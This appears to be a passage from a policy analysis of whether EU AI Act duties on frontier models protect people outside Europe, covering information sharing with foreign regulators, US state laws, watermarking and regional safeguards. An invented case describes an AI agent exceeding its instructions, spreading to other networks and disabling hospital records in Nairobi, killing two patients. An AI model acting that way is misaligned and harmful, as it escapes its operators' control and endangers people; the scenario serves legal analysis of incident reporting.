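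"Cross-border" here seems to include borders with countries outside the EU. The Commission could then tell Kenya's central bank that a new model is good at breaking into a certain kind of payment system, provided it disclosed no protected information. A cautious lawyer might say the term covers only borders inside the EU, since paragraph 5 deals separately with other countries. But paragraph 5 is about confidential information, which a warning can leave out. A company might still argue that its model's weaknesses are themselves a business secret.

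Under paragraph 5, the Commission and the member states "may exchange" confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only if the exchange is necessary, respects international and trade agreements, and is covered by an existing arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an arrangement, the Commission cannot share confidential details under this paragraph even if it wants to. Because the paragraph only permits sharing, even a country that has an arrangement cannot demand a Model Report.

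The paragraph also refers only to "regulatory authorities". Britain's AISI tests models but is not a regulator, so the foreign body best able to understand a Model Report may not qualify to receive it. The Commission could interpret the term broadly or send the information through a British regulator.

### Agreements with other countries

The EU has been negotiating AI agreements with several friendly governments, but none of those it has announced clearly meets the conditions of paragraph 5. The agreement with Singapore comes closest. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes an arrangement to share expertise, compare views on emerging trends and test general-purpose models together. Joint testing could reveal a dangerous ability to both sides at once. But the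 announcement does not mention companies' confidential reports, terms for protecting them, or any duty to warn.

Japan has waited longer for an administrative agreement on AI, which it and the EU promised to sign in May 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact*. A year later they were still promising to sign it, according to the *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting of the European Union – Japan Digital Partnership Council* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The same statement describes an "Early Warning Mechanism" through which the two sides share information about disruptions to the supply of semiconductors. Evidently they can agree to warn each other when they think it matters enough, but they have not yet done so for dangerous models.

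In June 2026 the EU and South Korea agreed to conclude an arrangement on AI, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union – Republic of Korea Summit* (2026). They also agreed to work towards starting negotiations on exchanging classified information, but not yet to exchange any. The second agreement could matter more for warnings, because a government may well classify a detailed account of a model's hacking ability.

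Canada and the EU have a memorandum on AI. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership Council* (2025) says that the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute intend to deepen their contacts and calls more detailed cooperation on safety research a "possibility".

The EU relies mostly on informal discussion with Britain. *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), describes dialogue, exchanges of information and joint work between the AI Office and Britain's AISI. The Commission has had a formal arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, since May 2024, but it concerns online platforms, and Niestadt mentions no equivalent for AI.

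Competition law shows what a stronger arrangement might contain. Under a recent agreement, the EU and Britain will notify each other of significant antitrust and merger investigations, EUbusiness reports, so the EU is willing to accept some duty to inform a foreign regulator. However, the authorities need a company's consent before they exchange its confidential information. This works tolerably for mergers because the companies usually want a quick decision from both sides. With a dangerous AI model, the same rule would let the developer keep confidential details out of a warning about its own product.

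Information may also travel slowly in the other direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead*, on cooperation between the AI Office and AISI, recommends regular channels for monitoring risk and reporting incidents, but expects confidentiality to keep some work separate. It notes that AISI handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily lets AISI test a model might stop doing so if the results went to an office that could fine it.

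All these partners are fairly rich countries with their own institutes. A country without an institute would need the Commission's warnings more, but would probably find it harder to convince the Commission that it could keep a Model Report secret.

### What any government can read for itself

A government without an arrangement has to rely on public sources. Under Article 52(6), the European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article sets no deadline, and no official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the duties began in August 2025 and the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since then.

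The list would help less than its title suggests, because the Act requires it to identify the models but not to describe their dangers. A developer could also object to listing a model it had not yet announced. Still, a foreign regulator could use the list to find out which models to ask about.

The Commission has also disclosed little about its investigations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties on risk. Cornelißen puts the number of companies at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients when she announced the requests, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This discretion is reasonable because a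 public accusation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong, but it meant that a government in Nairobi or Jakarta could not tell from the announcement whether the model its banks were using was under examination.

Companies publish more. The Code of Practice commits signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report should still give the main results of the risk assessment and describe the safeguards.

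Most leading American developers publish their frameworks, and with new models they release long "system cards" that report tests for hacking, biological weapons and other dangers. These cards are probably the best source a small country has. The EU cannot take much credit for them, because OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before the Code. The cards tend to come out on the day of the model's release, and they describe general abilities. A Kenyan official could learn from one that a model is very good at attacking corporate networks, but would then have to work out what that means for Kenyan banks.

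The G7 has its own voluntary reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The questionnaire covers general practices, so the answers describe how a developer handles incidents but don't report specific ones as they happen. The OECD also keeps a database of AI incidents, but it compiles this largely from news reports, so governments could already have learned much of its content from the press.

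### The network of national institutes

Kenya does belong to one relevant body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was a founding member, alongside the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others, when the network began work in November 2024. The members compare methods for testing models and run joint exercises. In one exercise, they tested two publicly available models in ten languages, including Swahili, which partly fills the gap that a developer would leave by testing only in European languages.

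The exercises have mostly used models that anyone could already obtain, and their purpose is to improve testing. No member has promised to tell the others when a company in its territory is about to release something dangerous. Members could still use the network to send such warnings, because they know each other and employ people who would understand the information.

Some members have gone further through bilateral arrangements. Under a memorandum of May 2026, Australia and Britain aim to share information about emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This is close in substance to a warning system, but it is only a stated aim between two allies.

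### What American governments collect

The United States would be the state of origin for many frontier models, so what its authorities know matters more than what the Commission knows. California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers to report, and the federal government has its own arrangement.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act follows it in many respects and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal framework comes from a presidential order of June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice, although the order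 disclaims any licensing requirement.

| Scheme | What the authorities receive | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Compute notices, safety frameworks, Model Reports, incident reports | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement, if the Commission chooses; the public sees summaries |
| SB 53 | Regular summaries of the risks of internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | California may pass incident reports to its governor, legislature and agencies and to the federal government; the public sees companies' frameworks and, from 2027, anonymised yearly totals |
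| RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | The public sees companies' frameworks and a yearly report from a new state office |
| US voluntary framework | Access to leading models up to 30 days before release | No foreign government has a right to see the results |

Under the federal framework, Washington gets the earliest look at a finished model, and it has been the least willing to discuss what it does with the information. The Information reported that, in early November, the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

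California's list of recipients for incident reports includes no foreign governments. A Californian official who wanted to warn Kenya would normally work through the federal government, which conducts foreign policy. SB 53 requires the state to provide a way for members of the public to report incidents. A Kenyan engineer could perhaps use it to tell California about an accident, but California would not have to share what it knew.

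### A model shuts down hospitals in Nairobi

An invented case shows how these rules would work together. A Californian developer sells an AI agent in Europe and Africa. The developer has signed the Code, its revenue is well above $500 million, and it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In June 2027 one of these agents, used by a business in Nairobi, exceeds its instructions, spreads to other networks and disables the records of several hospitals. Two patients die. On Monday 7 June the developer learns that its model was responsible.

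Kenya's government already knows that the hospitals have failed, but it may not know that an AI model caused the failure, whether copies of the model are still running elsewhere, or how to remove them.

| Rules | Who must receive a report, and by when | Must anyone tell Kenya? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | The AI Office, by 9 June if the hospitals count as critical infrastructure, otherwise by 17 June | No |
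| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, by 22 June; if more people are in imminent danger, an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | The new New York office, by 10 June | No |
| 2001 articles, if they bound the United States | Kenya and any other state at risk, without delay | Yes, the American government |

The two deaths make this a serious incident under the AI Act, despite the Act's "Union level" wording. The AI Office can then question the developer, and would want to know whether any European organisations were affected, as it did after the accidents of 2026. It could warn hospitals in Lyon, and Article 78 would not prevent it from sending Nairobi a similar warning. But whether to send that warning would be the Office's choice, and it could not attach the developer's confidential report unless Kenya had an arrangement under Article 78(5).

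SB 53 applies because the developer lost control of the model and people died. The 24-hour rule is the most promising part for Kenya, since it refers to an authority appropriate to the incident and does not expressly exclude foreign ones. A company might choose to call the Kenyan police, but calling only the FBI would probably satisfy the law.

If criminals had deliberately used the model to attack the hospitals, California would no longer require a report. The developer would not have lost control of the model, so SB 53 would generally require a report only if the harm was catastrophic, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two deaths are far below that threshold. The European rules would still require a report, because the Commission counts harm that a model causes indirectly.

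Under the 2001 articles on transboundary harm, the American government would have to contact Kenya by the fastest means available and give it the relevant information it had. It would also have to warn Uganda or Tanzania if their hospitals were at risk. If the agent had been running in a data centre in Ireland, though, Kenya might argue that Ireland was the state of origin.

However, the US federal government might learn of an incident too late, because California gives the developer up to 15 days to report it unless lives are in imminent danger, and California may then choose whether to forward the report. A treaty would need a domestic deadline closer to the Code's two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, followed by an obligation to tell the affected state.

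### The case for keeping reports secret

Companies object to wide disclosure mainly to protect trade secrets. A Model Report describes how a developer built and tested its best product, and a rival that read it might save months of work. Governments also object on security grounds, because a full account of how a model breaks into payment systems would show criminals how to do it.

The danger grows with the number of readers. Suppose that each government receiving a report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If five governments receive it, the chance of at least one leak is

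1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

If all 193 members of the UN receive it, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 86%.

The 1% figure is invented, and some governments would be much more careful than others. But some would also want to use the information. North Korea, for example, could be an affected state because a model could attack its hospitals and banks, but its hackers have also stolen large sums from foreign financial companies.

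Secrecy can also make reports to the Commission more candid, because an engineer who expects thirty foreign ministries to read a report will write more guardedly. Fines for misleading answers only partly solve this problem, because a company can answer every question accurately without volunteering anything more.

These are good reasons to protect the documents, but weaker reasons not to warn. In the Nairobi case, Kenya needs to know which systems are vulnerable, whether the agent is still active, how to stop it and whom to call. It doesn't need the training data or the developer's test scripts. Similarly, the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires a state to report details such as the time, place and nature of the accident and the radioactive material released, but doesn't require it to hand over the reactor's plans. National computer security teams, including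 Kenya's, also exchange warnings about flaws in ordinary software, often after giving the manufacturer time to prepare a fix.

*High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) discusses a related compromise called qualified transparency, which aims to make companies accountable while respecting confidentiality. The paper covers oversight of high-risk AI systems under the Act, but the idea extends naturally to foreign regulators. A small group with proven security could see more of the evidence, and everyone else at risk could receive a short warning.

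The recipient of a short warning must take it on trust, without the raw data that the 2001 articles would provide. If the AI Office told Kenya's central bank that a model might be able to empty mobile-payment accounts, the bank would have to choose between suspending the service and leaving its users' money exposed. The bank would reasonably ask how the AI Office knew, but without an arrangement under paragraph 5, much of the answer could be confidential.

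## Do safeguards adopted for Europe protect people elsewhere?

Kenyans could be protected from a new model that is good at breaking into mobile-payment accounts even if their central bank never heard of this ability. If the AI Office persuaded the developer to train the ability out of the model, criminals in Nairobi would get the safer version too. But if the developer only added a filter for users in Europe, Kenyans would be no better off.

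### What a company can confine to one market

Most safeguards fit fairly well into Siegmann and Anderljung's distinction between early and late forking. A company can hardly limit a safeguard to Europe if it is part of the model or of the computers that store it, but usually can if the safeguard is part of the service through which people use the model.

| Safeguard | Can a company limit it to Europe? | Who benefits if the EU requires it? |
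|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy | Everyone |
| Cleaning the training data, or training the model to refuse | Only by making and maintaining a second version | Everyone whom the model could harm |
| Tests before release | Not the knowledge gained, but the company can act on it in Europe alone | Everyone if the company changes the model, otherwise mainly Europeans |
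| Filters on questions and answers | Yes, by the user's account or location | Mainly Europeans, unless the company applies them worldwide |
| Identity checks on customers | Yes | The same |
| A later release date | Yes | Europeans, who wait while others find the faults |
| An order to withdraw the model | Yes, since it covers only the EU market | Mainly Europeans |

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether safeguards adopted for Europe protect people elsewhere, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. Christoph argues that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. With AI, the model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork differs, so a provider can cheaply give Europeans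 full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose safeguards may require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda goes further and argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice all operate on the model, which would make it too expensive to vary them by market.

Iradukunda probably overstates this. The Code calls for safeguards that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Its examples include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, but also adding filters and restricting access to vetted customers. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it largely chooses how to reduce the risk. If it uses a filter, it can also choose which countries to apply it in.

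A filter applied only to users in Europe would often fail to protect Europe. It would not stop a criminal in São Paulo from using the unfiltered service to attack a hospital in Lisbon, so a developer that relied on it would struggle to show the AI Office that the risk to Europe was acceptable. The need to protect Europe should therefore push companies to apply filters for hacking and biological weapons worldwide, but they have no comparable incentive to address a danger specific to Kenyan payment systems.

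### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

The clearest example in 2026 of a company applying an EU rule worldwide involves marking AI-generated content, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Since 2 August, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. In July, Anthropic and about 190 others signed a separate code of practice on marking.

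Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, which readers don't notice, but anyone who has the key can check whether a text's word choices fit the pattern. The method works poorly on short passages, and on facts and computer code, where often only one word is right, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

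Anthropic says it introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and that it applies the watermark worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region." The company is still looking at other approaches, so users outside Europe may eventually lose the watermark.

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls the decision perhaps the most significant sign of a Brussels effect among providers, but suggests that computing costs explain it. Running a separate service for each region can take many more chips than running a shared one. Suppose a company's European and American users each need 100 servers at their own busiest hour and 40 at the other group's. One shared pool needs 140 servers, while two separate pools need 200 in total.

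This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the watermark costs almost nothing to run, because the expense would come from separating the regions. But a watermark may not require separate servers. The method changes only how the system picks among likely words, so the same server could presumably apply it to one user and not the next. The Act's reach is another possible reason to mark text everywhere. The Act can cover text generated in Mumbai if the output is used in Europe, and a company that marks everything doesn't need to worry about where its text ends up.

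OpenAI made the opposite choice two months later. In October it began to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, and it let business customers anywhere switch the watermark on for some models, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The company said it was not making the watermark a global default at launch. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic's announcement angered some users, who feared that the watermark would affect the writing or label lightly edited work as machine-written. A company gains more by confining a safeguard to the place that requires it when the safeguard puts off more customers.

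People outside Europe need access to a detector to benefit fully from a watermark, even one applied worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the bodies that can apply for access, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and "EU civil society groups". A newspaper in Nairobi might qualify, but a Kenyan election-monitoring charity does not obviously fit the list, although the text it wants to check may well carry the watermark.

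The Act's effect here is fairly easy to identify because the companies started from different places. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier and not released it, so the EU rule seems to have changed what the company did. Google was already watermarking AI images and video, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents the company's signature as a continuation of that work. A reply on Google's developer forum, under *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, confirms that text from the Gemini API is also watermarked. OpenAI had been attaching origin information to its images since DALL·E 3, well before the deadline.

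CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day as the EU rule, and that Anthropic may have had both in mind. But California's law covers images, video and audio rather than text, so the EU still deserves most of the credit for watermarked text.

### Safety frameworks that came before the law

It is harder to credit the EU with the safeguards that matter most to other states, because companies began publishing frameworks for managing severe risks in September 2023, nearly two years before the EU's duties applied. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under its own policy, Anthropic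 released Claude Opus 4 worldwide in May 2025 with extra security and filters to block help with biological weapons.

These steps were not wholly independent of the EU, since it was already negotiating rules for such models in 2023 and a sensible company would have prepared for them. Still, someone in Kenya who benefits from a developer's tests for biological weapons probably owes that protection more to the developer's own policy than to the AI Act. A legal duty could add most at companies without such policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of five Western developers, and names no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

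OpenAI's documents give some idea of what the law added for a company that already had a framework. In May 2026 the company published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. This document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the one required by the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and in places went beyond the law. The new document describes a single process for assessing risk and a single programme for protecting model weights, as one would expect if separate European versions of these safeguards made no sense.

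The most visible European addition is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, but the Code requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation, so the new framework includes it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it moves the safeguard from the model to the service, so a company could monitor closely for manipulation before a German election and hardly at all before a Kenyan one.

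### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often kept new AI products out of Europe for a while after releasing them elsewhere.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023, and about 180 countries and territories by May | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts |
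| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law, and Britain and Switzerland waited too |

All four products had arrived before August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began, so these delays cannot show what effect those duties have. Meta had also begun withholding some of its Llama models from Europeans before then, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from nearly everyone, not just Europeans. Slaughter and May warned in September 2026 that the Act could delay or prevent the European release of some features and perhaps whole products, but gave no examples.

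The delays show how easily a company can vary a release date by country. If they protected anyone, they protected Europeans, while people elsewhere got the product sooner and discovered its faults first.

### How far other countries have copied the Act

A Kenyan law would matter more to Kenyans than a Californian company's decision about where to switch on a filter. But few states outside the EU have copied the AI Act's duties for frontier models, so people in most of them depend on such decisions.

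*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by the American think tank Brookings before the Act passed, predicted a limited Brussels effect. It expected companies to apply EU rules worldwide where one system serves a connected network. LinkedIn, for example, cannot easily separate its European data from the rest, so it would follow EU rules everywhere and resist conflicting laws in other countries. A firm that builds a separate CV-screening tool for each employer would follow EU rules only in Europe. Brookings also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because a notice is easy to add. But OpenAI's watermark suggests that companies may still limit an easy transparency measure to Europe if they think customers will dislike it.

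CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found in 2025 that few countries were imitating the Act. Peru had passed two AI laws along European lines, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. CEPA named Canada and Brazil as the only countries drafting similar frameworks, but Canada's bill had lapsed that January when parliament was prorogued. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia preferred lighter rules. CEPA attributes the lack of interest partly to the Act's complexity and the cost of assessing products before they go on sale. Many governments also see AI mainly as an opportunity, whereas they had seen privacy mainly as something to protect.

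South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, shares the EU's language of risk and transparency. Most of it concerns "high-impact" uses, the counterpart of the EU's high-risk tier. According to CEPA, developers of these systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit, and the largest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a general-purpose model is at least €15 million, roughly 700 times as much. The Korean law also requires companies with frontier systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, to identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry on what they have done. These companies therefore have a duty to the Korean government, although a €21,000 fine would be trivial for a large developer.

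Brazil's AI bill had not become law as of September 2026, according to Slaughter and May. Like the EU's rules, the Senate's December 2024 version mostly classifies AI by use but also has a section on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers of those models would have to document their tests and the remaining dangers before selling the models.

Schwab and colleagues looked more systematically at the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the twenty had some provision in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's law does not clearly contradict the finding on evaluation, since a company can assess risks without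 being required to test its model. Governments tended to regulate the companies that use AI, through agencies that already supervised those companies for other reasons. Where governments dealt with the models themselves, they mostly set up bodies to study them, and almost none of these bodies could act on what they found.

Schwab and colleagues say that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers. If Kenya passes such a law, developers may have to report directly to Kenya. It would then face the same question Europe faced over Mythos, but would have a much smaller market to bargain with.

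The laws most similar to the Act are in the United States, which the study leaves out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind frontier developers, but they are not copies of the Act. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found California's central concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. These laws may protect people abroad more than any imitation of the Act in a small country would, because most of the developers they cover work in the United States.

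### Where a model goes when Europe turns it away

If the Commission got a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market under Article 93, it would stay on sale everywhere else. Suppose 1,000 people around the world would use the model for a serious cyberattack, 150 of them in the EU, and half of those 150 get round the block by disguising their location. The withdrawal would then stop 75 of the 1,000 attackers. If attackers choose their targets without regard to where they live, the risk would fall by 7.5% for Europe and Kenya alike. These figures are invented, but the reduction would be small on any plausible figures. Europe would gain somewhat more protection against accidents, because its hospitals and banks would no longer be running the model.

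The threat of having to withdraw a model from the European market can do much more good than the withdrawal itself. A developer that wants to keep its European customers may retrain the model, and everyone then gets the safer version. If the developer leaves the European market instead, only Europeans lose access to the model.

A company might also launch first where the rules are weaker. Since the Model Report is due only at the European release, a developer could sell in India and Kenya for three months while it finished its tests for Brussels. The AI Office would benefit from three months of evidence from real use, but India and Kenya would have had no warning. CEPA also raises the possibility that capital and talent will move to more permissive countries. That seems a smaller worry for frontier models, since a developer cannot escape the Act by moving its laboratory.

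A risky model on sale elsewhere can also weaken the safeguards of more careful companies. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider releasing a less safe model if competitors have already done so. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence and procedures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). If the Office holds to this, it may protect people outside Europe more than any withdrawal order could, because a company that lowered its standards to keep up with a rival would probably lower them everywhere.

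Other governments can respond to a European ban if they hear about it. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot at the end of January 2025, and about two weeks later South Korea suspended new downloads of the app after its own inquiry. Both acted over privacy, and South Korea might have acted even if Italy had not. But a regulator in Nairobi that read about a withdrawal in Europe would at least know which model to worry about, even if the AI Office kept the reasons confidential.

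The American order against Fable 5 had a wider effect than a European ban would, because Anthropic built a filter to satisfy the US government and deployed it to users everywhere.
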